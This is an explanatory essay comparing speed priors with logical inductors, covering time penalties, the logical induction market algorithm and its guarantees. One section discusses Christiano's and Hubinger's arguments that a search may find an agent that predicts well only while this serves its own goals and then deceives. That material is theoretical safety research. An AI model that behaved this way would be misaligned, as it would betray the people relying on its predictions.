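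The 1/t penalty is small compared with the work involved because, in bits, it grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Suppose that the direct program above takes 2^400 steps and simulating the inhabited universe takes 2^600. The simulation takes 2^200 (about 10^60) times as many steps, but its extra penalty is only 200 bits, or 25 bytes. The extra penalty depends on the ratio of the running times, so adding 2^200 steps to a computation of 2^400 steps would increase its penalty by almost nothing.

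| Prior | Direct program: 1,300 bits, 2^400 steps | Inhabited universe: 1,100 bits, 2^600 steps | Odds for the inhabited universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(-1300) | 2^(-1100) | 2^200 to 1 |
| S_Kt | 2^(-1700) | 2^(-1700) | 1 to 1 |
| S_Fast | 2^(-3000) | 2^(-2800) | 2^200 to 1 |

Under S_Kt, the time penalty exactly cancels the inhabited universe's 200-bit advantage in length. If the inhabited universe were 50 bits shorter still, S_Kt would favour it by 2^50 to 1. S_Fast gives no protection here, because it counts the difference in length twice. The inhabited universe would have to take 2^400 times as many steps as the direct program for the odds under S_Fast to be even.

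The time penalty does work with other numbers. If the inhabitants' only advantage were the 30 to 40 bits from Xu's guesses, S_Kt would cancel it once their universe took between a billion and a trillion times as many steps as the direct program. A universe whose civilisation has to simulate many others could easily take more steps than that. But nobody knows how many more bits the inhabited universe saves through simpler laws or a simpler output rule, so there is no general answer to whether the penalty is large enough.

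### When the true theory is also slow

A time penalty therefore works best if the data have a fast direct explanation. A full simulation of physics would itself be heavily penalised. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant argues that a time limit will usually rule out our own universe as a hypothesis, because it is so inefficient to compute. The best remaining program may then be a more efficient method of induction with a prior of its own. Another participant replies that most of science already consists of approximations that are fast to compute, and that a computable predictor with good error bounds is good enough.

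Quantum mechanics strengthens this objection. On an ordinary machine, exact simulation of every particle is so slow that the direct program has to use approximations, which require extra code. Suppose 500 bits of extra code reduce its running time to 2^200 steps. Its total under S_Kt is then 1,300 + 500 + 200 = 2,000 bits.

The inhabited universe can have classical laws that are quick to simulate, as in the Game of Life. Its inhabitants can devise the approximations, which takes computation but doesn't lengthen the program. If its penalised length is still 1,700 bits, S_Kt gives it 2^300 times the weight of the direct program. The time penalty has then made the problem worse, because the direct program has to include code for the approximations. If we count steps on a quantum machine instead, the direct program doesn't need that code, and the two hypotheses have equal weight again.

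A review published with Xu's post attributes the problem to a different feature of the prior. Every hypothesis has to reproduce the data of one particular observer, so a theory of physics needs additional bits to specify where that observer is. A time penalty does not change the number of bits this takes. The reviewer expects the same weakness in any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and describes the world from its own position, including one with a speed prior.

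### Fast programs that reason internally

A program may also contain a reasoning agent without simulating a universe. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, considers a search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past. The search might find an agent that predicts well only because this serves its own goals, and that will stop predicting well when circumstances change. He asks whether choosing the smallest circuit, meaning the loop-free network with the fewest logic gates, would exclude such agents.

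The argument for preferring small circuits is that an agent has to think about when to deceive as well as do the task, so removing the thinking about deception should leave a smaller circuit that does the task equally well. This is hard to prove. Christiano notes that if the agent's workings are scrambled, no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. A proof therefore can't rely on an efficient method for removing the agent.

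*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a conditional argument that a time penalty may not remove such hypotheses. Suppose that for some set of tasks the smallest circuit learns as it runs, searching for a suitable strategy for whichever task it receives. Suppose also that on at least one task this search finds a deceptive strategy. Then one can construct a task for which the smallest circuit itself behaves deceptively.

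The argument works because a fast search doesn't necessarily find a fast program. Suppose a program must find a rule and apply it 1,000 times. A 20-bit rule takes 10,000 steps per use and a 30-bit rule takes 100, so using the longer rule would save about ten million steps. But trying every 30-bit candidate would take more than a billion steps, even at one step each. The program with the lowest total running time therefore uses the slower rule, and a time penalty on the whole program does little to limit what that rule computes in its 10,000 steps.

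Hubinger's argument doesn't show that the smallest circuits for ordinary prediction tasks are deceptive. Critics doubt its first assumption, that internal search is ever the most efficient solution to the tasks people care about. By 2022, researchers had proposed several ways to extend the penalty to the programs that a search finds, but these relied on toy models and intuition rather than proof. The claim that the smallest circuit contains no deceptive agents was also still a conjecture.

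The results don't transfer directly to speed priors either. Circuit size counts every gate, including gates that operate at the same time, whereas running time counts successive steps. Choosing the smallest circuit is much stricter than applying a speed prior. It rules out any circuit with even one unnecessary gate, while S_Kt only halves the weight of a program that takes twice as long. If agents can survive the stricter rule, the logarithmic penalty in S_Kt is unlikely to remove them.

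## How a logical inductor limits computation

A logical inductor is a procedure that sets prices for mathematical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues defined the standard that these prices must meet and gave an algorithm that meets it. The limit on computation applies to the traders, the programs that trade at these prices for profit, and there is no added penalty for slow hypotheses.

### Sentences as shares

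The sentences belong to a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can describe what computer programs do, so the sentences can also make claims about programs, such as that a certain program prints 0 when its input is 7. Each sentence corresponds to a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

Every day the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence, and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75 per cent. In the algorithm, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day, so the reasoner can list them all. This list shows what the reasoner believes now, as distinct from what it could work out with more time.

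A second procedure, the deductive process, proves sentences slowly. On day n it might release every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees these theorems as they arrive and aims to assign good probabilities to other sentences long before their proofs appear.

### Traders and exploitation

On day n, a trader outputs a strategy, a rule that turns prices up to and including that day's into buy and sell orders. One trader might find "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. It buys four shares of the first sentence and sells three of the second and one of the third. The purchase costs $3.60 and the sales bring in $1.13, so the trader pays $2.47 overall.

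To judge whether a trader is making money, we need to value its shares before we know which sentences are true, and some are never proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labelling the sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems released so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". They call each labelling a plausible world, and the trader's holdings have a definite value in each one.

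A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, when both are measured over all days and all worlds plausible on those days.

Suppose a share of "17 × 19 = 323" costs 50 cents every day and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 20. A trader buys 0.8 − p shares at price p, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. At 50 cents it buys 0.3 of a share each day for 15 cents. By day 19 it has spent $2.85, all of which it loses in a world where the sentence is false. From day 20 the sentence is true in every plausible world. By day 100 the trader has paid $15 for 30 shares worth $30, and it continues to gain 15 cents a day. Its possible loss never exceeds $2.85 and its gain has no limit, so it exploits the market.

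A trader can also exploit a market without ever holding a share that pays out. In an early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sentence and its negation whose shares always cost 40 cents each. One share of each costs 80 cents in total, and exactly one of the two is worth a dollar. A trader who buys the pair every day therefore gains 20 cents a day, even if neither sentence can be proved from the axioms.

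### The criterion and its root in Dutch books

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of market prices that no trader can exploit using strategies computed in polynomial time. This requirement is called the logical induction criterion.

The criterion relaxes the requirement in the Dutch book argument, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti used to defend the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bookmakers with limited computing power. They also allow the reasoner to lose money, as long as no single bookmaker can win an unlimited amount from a limited stake.

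The second concession means that mistakes on finitely many days don't matter. If we set every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee the quality of the prices on any particular day.

The criterion is still more demanding than it looks. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to have two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow.

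### Prices at which a trader gains nothing

The first of the algorithm's three parts, MarketMaker, protects the reasoner against a single known trader. It takes the trader's strategy for the day and searches for prices at which that strategy earns almost nothing in any world.

A simple rule for adjusting prices shows why such prices exist. The rule takes a price in dollars and adds the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, or subtracts the number it would sell, cutting the result off at 0 and 1. The trader in the example buys 0.3 of a share at 50 cents, so the rule raises the price to 80 cents. At 80 cents the trader neither buys nor sells, so the rule leaves the price unchanged, which makes 80 cents a fixed point. If MarketMaker sets the price there, the trader can't gain, even though the sentence is true and a dollar would be a better price.

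Suppose another trader reads each day's theorems, sees the proof on day 20 and orders one share at any price. The rule pushes the price up to 1 and keeps it there, so the trader pays a dollar for a share worth a dollar and gains nothing. Similarly, a trader who insists on selling can sell only at a price of zero.

With many sentences, the rule adjusts all the prices at once. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule that maps a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Here the cube has one dimension for each sentence the trader mentions, and the unmoved point is a set of prices at which the trader gains nothing.

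The theorem applies only if a small change in prices produces a small change in the trader's orders, so the definition of a trader requires this continuity. Without it, a stable price might not exist. For example, given the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", a trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above trades at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must order nothing at some price in between. For a series of such sentences with the threshold at 80 cents, the early draft shows that the prices approach 80 cents so closely that traders cannot tell whether the prices are above or below it.

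The exact fixed point may be irrational, so MarketMaker uses an approximation. On day n it searches through tables of fractional prices until it finds a table at which the trader gains at most 2^(-n) dollars in any world. On day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent. A price of 79.6 cents would do, because the trader then buys 0.004 of a share and gains at most 0.08 cents. Over any finite number of days these limits add up to less than a dollar, so the trader's total gain does too.

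### Budgets

There are infinitely many traders, and the reasoner doesn't know which are competent, so the algorithm merges them into one large trader and gives that to MarketMaker. But limiting the merged trader's gain does not by itself limit each member's gain. If one member lost money without limit, another could win without limit while the total stayed below a dollar.

The second part of the algorithm, Budgeter, prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. In each plausible world, the money the trader has left is this budget plus its worth so far. If the day's order could lose more than that in any plausible world, Budgeter scales the order down until the trader can afford it in all of them. For example, a trader with a dollar left that orders four shares at 50 cents each gets only two. A trader whose own strategy would already have lost b dollars in some plausible world stops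 trading altogether.

Budgeter leaves a trader's trades unchanged if the trader's losses would never reach its budget. Every trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so some budget is large enough for it. Nobody knows in advance how large the budget has to be, so the algorithm enters each trader many times, with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on.

### Combining the traders

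The third part, TradingFirm, lists all traders and adds up their orders. Each entry pairs a program with a polynomial, such as n^2 or n^5 + 3. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid strategy in that time, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, that entry makes no trade. Every polynomial-time trader appears in the list with a polynomial large enough for it to finish.

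The kth trader joins on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. TradingFirm multiplies the kth trader's orders with budget b by 2^(-k-b) and adds up the results. MarketMaker then sets the day's prices against this combined order.

The combined trader gains less than a dollar in total, which limits how much any one member can win. Trader k with budget b loses at most b dollars, which its weight reduces to b·2^(-k-b), and these weighted losses add up to at most 2 dollars over all members. The weighted gain of any one member is therefore at most 3 dollars, and its own gain is at most 3·2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of 1 dollar, the maximum is $192 for the fifth trader and about 10^31 dollars for the hundredth. Both limits are finite, so neither trader exploits the market.

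The same parts explain how the prices adjust to evidence. Suppose that a new true sentence of the same kind appears each day and the deductive process proves it a day later. The first trader in the list values each share at 80 cents and buys 0.8 − p shares when the price is p dollars. The second values each share at 40 cents and buys 0.4 − p. Summed over all budgets, the first trader's weight is 1/2 and the second's is 1/4. If we ignore every other trader, their weighted orders cancel at about 67 cents, where the first buys 0.13 of a share and the second sells 0.27.

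The second trader loses about 9 cents per sentence. After 12 days its 1-dollar version runs out of money, which halves the trader's weight and raises the price to 72 cents. After about 23 days its 2-dollar version runs out too, and the price rises to about 76 cents. Traders further down the list that treat these sentences as certain will eventually push the price past 80 cents. In general, as the early draft describes, foolish traders soon lose their money, while successful ones can afford larger trades and have more influence on prices.

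### Where running time counts

The list includes only traders that run in polynomial time. A betting strategy that needs 2^n steps on day n is excluded, so the criterion allows it to win without limit.

Among eligible traders, the weight 2^(-k-b) depends only on a trader's place in the list and its budget, so a trader that takes n^50 steps has the same weight as one that takes n steps would have in the same place. A list that puts larger polynomials later would give slow traders less initial weight, but the proof works for any computable list. A trader's place also never changes, so this disadvantage would not grow from day to day as the penalty in a speed prior does.

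The limit also applies only to the steps needed to write down a strategy, and a short sentence can describe a very long computation. Suppose a program needs 2^(2^n) steps on input n. A trader can write "the program prints 0 on input n" in roughly as many steps as it takes to write down the program and n, and can bet on this sentence without running the program. The program's running time affects how soon the deductive process can settle the bet, but not the weight of any trader that bets on it.

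The reasoner may use far more time than any trader, since it has to run the traders and then search for prices. It must take more than polynomial time for the same reason that any predictor must use more computation than the class it learns allows.

### Learning patterns before anyone can check them

The first guarantee is that the price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of some sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader that never held more than one share could buy below 40 cents and sell above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. This trader would exploit the market, which a logical inductor does not allow. A trader that bought 10 shares in the first round, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third would also gain in every round, but its possible loss would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting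 the market.

In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability. Theorems have a price of 1, sentences that the axioms refute have a price of 0, and if A implies B then B's price is at least A's. A reasoner could price theorems correctly in the limit just by pricing every sentence at 0 and raising each one to 1 when its proof is found. But it would break the laws of probability on sentences that the axioms can't settle, since it would leave both the sentence and its negation at 0 forever. The stronger guarantees concern the prices of sentences long before their proofs are found.

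Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general, and the program takes longer and longer on larger inputs. For each input n, running the program to the end proves the claim for that input, but this proof may not appear until day 2^n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to the sentence about input n still approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however long their proofs are.

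The proof again uses a patient trader. Whenever the nth sentence costs less than 90 cents on day n, the trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process proves the sentence, and then looks for the next such opportunity. It gains at least 10 cents each time and never has more than 90 cents at risk. If there were infinitely many opportunities, it would exploit the market, so there are only finitely many. The argument works for any threshold below a dollar. Having to wait until day 2^n for a proof does not weaken the argument, because the definition of exploitation has no deadline.

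Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many results without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who checked them. After enough of Ramanujan's claims have turned out to be right, Hardy can reasonably trust the next one, even if its proof is far beyond him. Similarly, if an efficient method generates only programs that halt, a logical inductor comes to assign a high probability to their halting. If a method generates programs that never halt, the inductor at least comes to assign a high probability to their running for a very long time.

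A logical inductor also learns relations between sentences whose truth it can't yet determine. In the example, exactly one of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" is true for each input, and the three prices on day n eventually add up to about a dollar. If they added up to $1.20, a trader could sell one share of each, later pay out one dollar and keep 20 cents.

A logical inductor can become confident in each instance of a general rule without becoming certain of the rule. The sentence "for every n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" has no proof, so its limiting price stays below 1, even though the price of each instance goes to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can have consistent beliefs in the limit and also become certain of a general claim once it has seen every instance, as some people have wanted a reasoner to do.

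### Distant digits of π

Many sequences mix true and false sentences in no apparent order. In the paper's example, the nth sentence is the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position is the nth value of a version of the Ackermann function. The function grows so fast that computing these digits in time soon becomes hopeless, although the sentences remain short.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth such sentence on day n approaches 10 cents if the digits look random to traders. The digits look random if no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite series of them in which 7s appear at a rate other than one in ten. The same applies to the other nine digits, so each value has a probability of about 10 per cent. Once the deductive process computes a digit, the price of the sentence that gives its true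 value goes to a dollar and the prices of the others go to zero.

If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share on each of 100 digits and collect $15. About ten of the digits would be 7s, so the trader would pay out about $10 and keep about $5. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader could make a similar profit by buying shares. Only a price near 10 cents gives neither buyers nor sellers a reliable profit.

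The result depends on an unproved assumption, since nobody has even proved that all ten digits occur equally often in π. It also depends on the traders' time limit, because a trader with enough time to compute the digits could predict them perfectly.

A correct price can stay far from the proportion of sentences that are true for a long time. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group has its own distant digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Before anyone can compute the digit, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence in the group. If the group of 1,000 is all true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true. If the next 10,000 are all false, the proportion drops to at most 10 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of their theorem that covers such groups, and the prices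 still approach 50 cents.

### Beliefs after unlimited thinking

A logical inductor can also predict data from the outside world. We add symbols b1, b2, b3, ... that the axioms do not constrain, and let each one stand for a bit of data. The sentence "b1 is false, b2 is true and b3 is true" describes the data 011. To account for an observation B, we divide the probability of "A and B" by the probability of B, as in ordinary probability theory. The resulting probabilities form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added.

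Let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the sentence that describes the data x, after unlimited thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C such that

P∞(x) ≥ C·M(x) for every string x,

where M is the Solomonoff prior. The limiting prices therefore dominate M, and M's guarantees of learning carry over at the cost of a constant. The inequality has no term for running time. If a 100-bit program prints the data, P∞(x) is at least C·2^(-100), whether the program takes n steps or 2^(2^n).

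A simpler result shows why traders with limited time can enforce this. If the axioms do not refute a sentence, its limiting price must be above zero. A trader could start with a dollar and spend 50 cents on one share when the price falls to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls to 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell towards zero, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for a dollar in total. There would always be some plausible world in which each share is worth a dollar, so the trader's possible gain would have no limit. This strategy is quick to compute even if the sentence describes the output of an extremely slow program.

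M doesn't dominate P∞, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, one that settles every sentence, and M gives that set none. P∞ is also a true probability distribution, unlike M, which can give the continuations of a sequence less total probability than the sequence itself.

These results concern the limit. Each day's prices are computable, but P∞ is not, and no computable function gives, in general, the number of days a theorem's price takes to come within a given distance of 1. Such a function could be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible for axioms as strong as those of Peano arithmetic.

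### Why polynomial time is a convention

Garrabrant and colleagues say their framework is "not wedded" to polynomial time, and in their shorter 2017 paper they describe the choice as "not crucial to the definition". They chose polynomial time because it is convenient in proofs. For example, a strategy that runs one polynomial-time procedure inside another still takes polynomial time. Counting only traders that take about n^2 steps would give a less capable inductor that could run faster.

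Any logical inductor that resists polynomial-time traders contains one that resists exponential-time traders. The original market's prices on day 2^(2^n) become the new market's prices on day n, so days 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the new market use the prices from days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The new market's deductive process releases its theorems on the same sparse schedule.

To prove this, suppose some exponential-time trader exploits the new market. We can build a trader for the original market that does nothing on ordinary days and copies the exponential-time trader's orders on the sparse ones. On day N = 2^(2^n), the copying trader may take a number of steps polynomial in N, which is more than enough. The table shows this for an exponential-time trader that needs 2^(n^2) steps on day n of the new market.

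| Day n of the new market | Day 2^(2^n) of the original market | Steps the trader needs, 2^(n^2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 512 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | about 34 million |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 6.9 × 10^10 |

From day 4 onwards, the number of steps is at most the original market's day number. The copying trader therefore runs in polynomial time and exploits the original market, which contradicts the assumption that the original market is a logical inductor.

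The same argument works for other pairs of time limits if the days are sparse enough. It doesn't work in reverse, because even if the prices on the sparse days resist exponential-time traders, the prices on the days between them could be anything and may not even converge. The limit on traders thus determines how early a pattern must appear in the prices. With a polynomial limit, patterns that only exponential-time traders can find still appear in the prices on the sparse days.

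### What the algorithm costs

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They give no figure for its running time, which they describe as "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and searches possible prices.

The search for prices makes a fast running time unlikely. Suppose the day's strategies mention 50 sentences. Even if prices came only in whole cents, there would be 101^50, or about 10^100, possible price tables. To check one table, MarketMaker may have to calculate the combined trader's gain in 2^50, or about 10^15, worlds. It stops at the first table that passes, and a cleverer search might need far fewer steps, but the construction does not include one. According to a footnote in the early draft, the authors designed the algorithm for ease of proof.

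Spending more time on each day's prices should generally reduce the number of days they take to become accurate, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify by how much. The 2017 paper also describes the way the algorithm updates its beliefs as "not very transparent". A price moves because the balance of orders among many traders has changed, and this balance need not correspond to any argument a person could follow.

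The algorithm also doesn't direct its computation toward relevant questions. A person who must choose between two bridge designs by noon would want to spend the morning on the few calculations that affect the choice. A logical inductor instead assigns probabilities to whatever sentences appear in its traders' strategies, and nothing makes those strategies focus on the sentences that matter to the decision. Garrabrant and colleagues list efficiency and the ability to focus on relevant questions as desirable properties of a reasoner, and acknowledge that their algorithm has neither.

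## The two approaches on the same problems

The Solomonoff prior M is not computable, but both speed priors are, and so are a logical inductor's prices on any given day. This suggests that penalising slow programs may make M more like a logical inductor. Two problems test this idea: a law that is short to state but slow to compute, and a sequence in which only every other digit is predictable.

### A law that is slow to compute

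Suppose a 100-bit program takes 2^n steps to print the first n digits of a sequence, and the data match it exactly. M gives this program a weight of 2^(-100) however many digits arrive. S_Kt divides that weight by 2^n, so it halves with each digit the program gets right, and after 40 digits it has fallen by a factor of about a trillion. The weight of a lookup table also roughly halves with each digit, but it doesn't start with the 100-bit penalty, so it stays above the program's weight until the data are about 10^30 digits long. If the digits have no simpler pattern, the forecasts of S_Kt stay close to one half.

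In a logical inductor, the law can be a sentence: "for every n, the nth observation is the nth digit that this program prints." A trader can buy shares in this sentence without running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any sentence the axioms don't refute has a limiting price of at least C·2^(-κ), where κ is the length in bits of the sentence's shortest description and C is a fixed positive constant. This bound has no term for the program's running time.

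For the logical inductor, the running time causes a delay instead. If the deductive process can confirm a computation of N steps by about day N, it confirms the program's 20th digit after about a million days and the 40th after about a trillion. The wait in days equals the factor by which S_Kt reduces the law's weight. The wait for any particular digit eventually ends, but S_Kt never restores the lost weight, since running the program to the end only confirms that the penalty was as large as expected.

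Neither approach helps predict the 41st digit on day 41. Both give it a probability of about one half, S_Kt because lookup tables have most of the weight and a logical inductor because no trader has had time to compute the digit. If the digit is observed only after the computation has finished, a logical inductor that gives the law a high probability can predict it, but S_Kt still can't.

While it waits, a logical inductor can still learn the range of a slow program's outputs and the relations between them. Garrabrant and colleagues state these results for the nth sentence on day n, but that schedule isn't essential. If a polynomial-time program can list a sequence of theorems, then for large enough n the inductor gives the n^2-th theorem a high price by day n.

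On this problem, a time penalty moves M away from a logical inductor. Each term of S_Kt is a term of M divided by a running time, so S_Kt never gives data more probability than M does. The inductor's limiting prices, P∞, are at least a constant times M. Therefore

P∞(x) ≥ C·M(x) ≥ C·S_Kt(x) for all data x,

and the gap between M and S_Kt grows as the data get longer.

### When only half the digits are predictable

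Scott Garrabrant gave an example in which Bayesian prediction goes wrong. The even-numbered digits of a sequence are all 1, and the odd-numbered digits are too hard to predict. The predictor uses a mixture of two hypotheses. The coin-flip hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a 1 at every even-numbered position and treats the odd-numbered digits as fair coin tosses. The misleading hypothesis predicts every odd-numbered digit correctly, but assigns a probability of only 10 per cent to a 1 at some even-numbered positions.

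In the table, the hypotheses start with equal weights. The misleading hypothesis gains one bit on its rival with every odd digit. It loses log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, when it gives a true digit a probability of 10 per cent, so four odd digits are enough to offset one misleading forecast.

| Event | Change in the misleading hypothesis's lead | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ten odd digits | +10 bits | 10 bits |
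| One misleading forecast | −3.3 bits | 6.7 bits |
| Four more odd digits | +4 bits | 10.7 bits |
| Another misleading forecast | −3.3 bits | 7.4 bits |

With a lead of 10 bits, the misleading hypothesis has about a thousand times the weight of its rival, so the mixture also gives the true even digit a probability of only about 10 per cent. This can happen on every fourth even digit forever, so the mixture never comes to predict 1 reliably on the even digits, even though they are all 1.

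The Bayesian mixture is working as designed, because the misleading hypothesis is the better predictor overall. Over four odd digits and one misleading forecast, it loses 3.3 bits, while the coin-flip hypothesis loses 4. The coin-flip hypothesis is completely right about the even digits, but it loses nearly all its weight because it predicts the odd ones no better than chance.

A trader can bet on the even digits alone. If the price of a true even digit fell below 90 cents infinitely often, this trader could exploit the market as the patient buyer of cheap theorems would, so this happens only finitely often in a logical inductor. If we add the misleading hypothesis as a trader, it can profit from the odd digits only until their prices are correct, and it loses money to the other trader each time it pushes down the price of an even digit.

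Garrabrant and colleagues call this principle "Keep the experts small". A trader doesn't need to predict the whole sequence, or even judge whether a sentence is true. For example, a trader that buys a sentence and its negation for 80 cents in total profits whichever is true.

A participant in the discussion objected that Garrabrant's complaint can't be right, because it applies to Bayesian reasoning in general and any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian. Garrabrant replied that the complaint applies only where the prior gives the true sequence probability zero. If one hypothesis in the mixture predicted the whole sequence with a finite total loss, it would eventually outweigh the others. In mathematics, though, no computable hypothesis settles every sentence correctly, so a method has to learn from hypotheses that are right about only some sentences.

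### What protects M, and what a time penalty adds

M can handle the even digits mainly because of which hypotheses it contains, not how it combines them. For any program that predicts the odd digits and misleads on the even ones, a slightly longer program makes the same forecasts on the odd digits but always predicts a 1 on the even ones. If the correction takes 30 bits, ten misleading forecasts are enough to put the corrected program ahead. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff induction learns any such predictable part of a sequence, however hard the rest is. M loses this protection if we add an uncomputable hypothesis to the mixture without adding its corrected version. A logical inductor doesn't have this weakness, because its small traders can correct the price whatever else we add.

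A time penalty removes the misleading hypothesis only if the odd digits take exponential time to compute. If its program takes 2^(cn) steps for n digits, S_Kt penalises it by c bits per digit. The program gains one bit on every odd digit, or half a bit per digit on average, so if c is above 0.5 it falls behind the coin-flip hypothesis even if it never makes a misleading forecast. If c is 0.25, it can make a misleading forecast about every 13 digits without falling behind. If it runs in n^3 steps, its penalty after a million digits is only 60 bits, compared with half a million bits gained on the odd digits. S_Fast doubles both the gains and the losses from misleading forecasts, so c would have to be above 1 to remove the program completely.

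Even where the penalty reduces the weight of a program that predicts badly, it does so because the program is slow, not because its predictions are wrong. An equally slow program that predicts every digit correctly loses weight at the same rate. The penalty can't apply to an uncomputable hypothesis that we add by hand, because such a hypothesis has no running time. S_Kt is still a weighted mixture of complete forecasts, so changing the weights does not remove its difference from a logical inductor.

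### Using M for mathematics

One might try to predict mathematical truths with M instead of a market. We could number the sentences of arithmetic, write 1 for each provable sentence and 0 for each of the others, and have M predict the resulting sequence. According to an online post, M would learn every computable regularity in such a sequence, including relations between sentences, such as the rule that if A and "A implies B" are both provable, then so is B.

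A commenter asked for a proof and pointed out that the 2011 theorem covers only digits that follow from earlier ones. Suppose digits 1,000 and 2,000 are certain to be equal. The theorem applies to forecasts of digit 2,000 made after digit 1,000 has appeared, but nobody has proved that M will give the two digits the same probability before then. It might give one 70 per cent and the other 40, and a trader could profit from the difference. The author agreed and retracted the claim.

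A statement's probability need not rise to 1, even if the prior gives it positive probability and the data never contradict it. The author had assumed that it must, then found a simple counterexample. Take a prior split equally between "the even digits are 0 and the odd digits are random" and "the odd digits are 0 and the even digits are random", and let the data be all zeros. The first zero, in an odd position, lowers the probability of the first hypothesis from 1/2 to 1/3, because that hypothesis gave it a probability of only 1/2. The next zero raises it back to 1/2, and it alternates between these values for ever, although the even digits are always 0. The author would be surprised if M had the same problem with computable hypotheses, but could not prove that it doesn't.

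Garrabrant and colleagues identify another obstacle, which arises if one conditions M on another axiom of Peano arithmetic each day. The probability that M gives to all the axioms so far must tend to zero, whereas the limiting prices of a logical inductor do not. If M's probability didn't tend to zero, one could use M to generate, with positive probability, a complete and consistent list of answers to every question in arithmetic, which is impossible. The conditional probabilities are therefore ratios of quantities that both tend to zero, and they may behave badly.

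The post suggests trying a speed prior next, but a commenter's reply shows the difficulty. A short program can find every theorem by searching through all possible proofs, but no computable function bounds the search time. A lookup table of the first N answers needs only about N bits and N steps, so under a speed prior it eventually outweighs the search. Fast programs that capture part of the pattern would keep some weight, but a time penalty does nothing to make M's probabilities for two unproved sentences agree.

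### Does a logical inductor learn in any reasonable time?

Much of the case for logical inductors rests on their eventual behaviour. One critic argued in an online discussion that this is too weak a basis for hopes of practical methods. The logical induction criterion rules out unlimited profit for any trader but doesn't limit how long a trader can keep profiting. For each pattern, there is some day after which prices follow it, but no single day works for all patterns. On any given day, infinitely many traders have not yet joined the market.

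The critic compared two ways of finding a root of an equation. Newton's method improves a guess at each step, while the other method tries all fractions one at a time in an arbitrary order. Both come as close to the root as one likes, but only Newton's method makes steady progress. The critic also imagined an inductor that stops adding traders after an enormous number of them. It would no longer satisfy the criterion, but its prices would stay the same as the original inductor's for longer than anyone will live. If so, the criterion can't be what makes the prices useful.

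Another participant pointed out that the problem is worse in logic than in most of computer science. A slow algorithm can often be improved, but no improvement can give a computable bound on how long each theorem's price takes to settle close to 1, because no such bound exists.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a related theory of forecasting, replied that no learning method could learn all patterns by a single deadline. If two models agree for the first billion observations, no method can tell them apart before then. In Bayesian prediction, too, the time it takes to learn a hypothesis depends on its prior weight. She considers the criterion an existence proof and a necessary step towards stronger results.

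She also gave a bound that applies at every finite time. Each trader has a weight, and each possible budget has a weight too. If a trader's losses always stay below b dollars, its gains never exceed

average budget / (trader's weight × total weight of budgets above b).

Suppose a trader has weight 2^(-20), and budgets of 1, 2 and 3 dollars have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on. The average budget is 2 dollars, and budgets above 1 dollar have a total weight of 1/2. A trader that always risks less than a dollar can gain at most about 4.2 million dollars. If it makes at least 10 cents from each mistaken price, it can profit from at most 42 million mistakes.

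The limit is much lower if the trader reinvests. A trader that starts with 90 cents and puts all its money into true sentences priced at 90 cents or less increases its money by at least a ninth each time. It would pass 4.2 million dollars after about 146 mistakes, so there can't be more than that for a pattern that takes 20 bits to describe.

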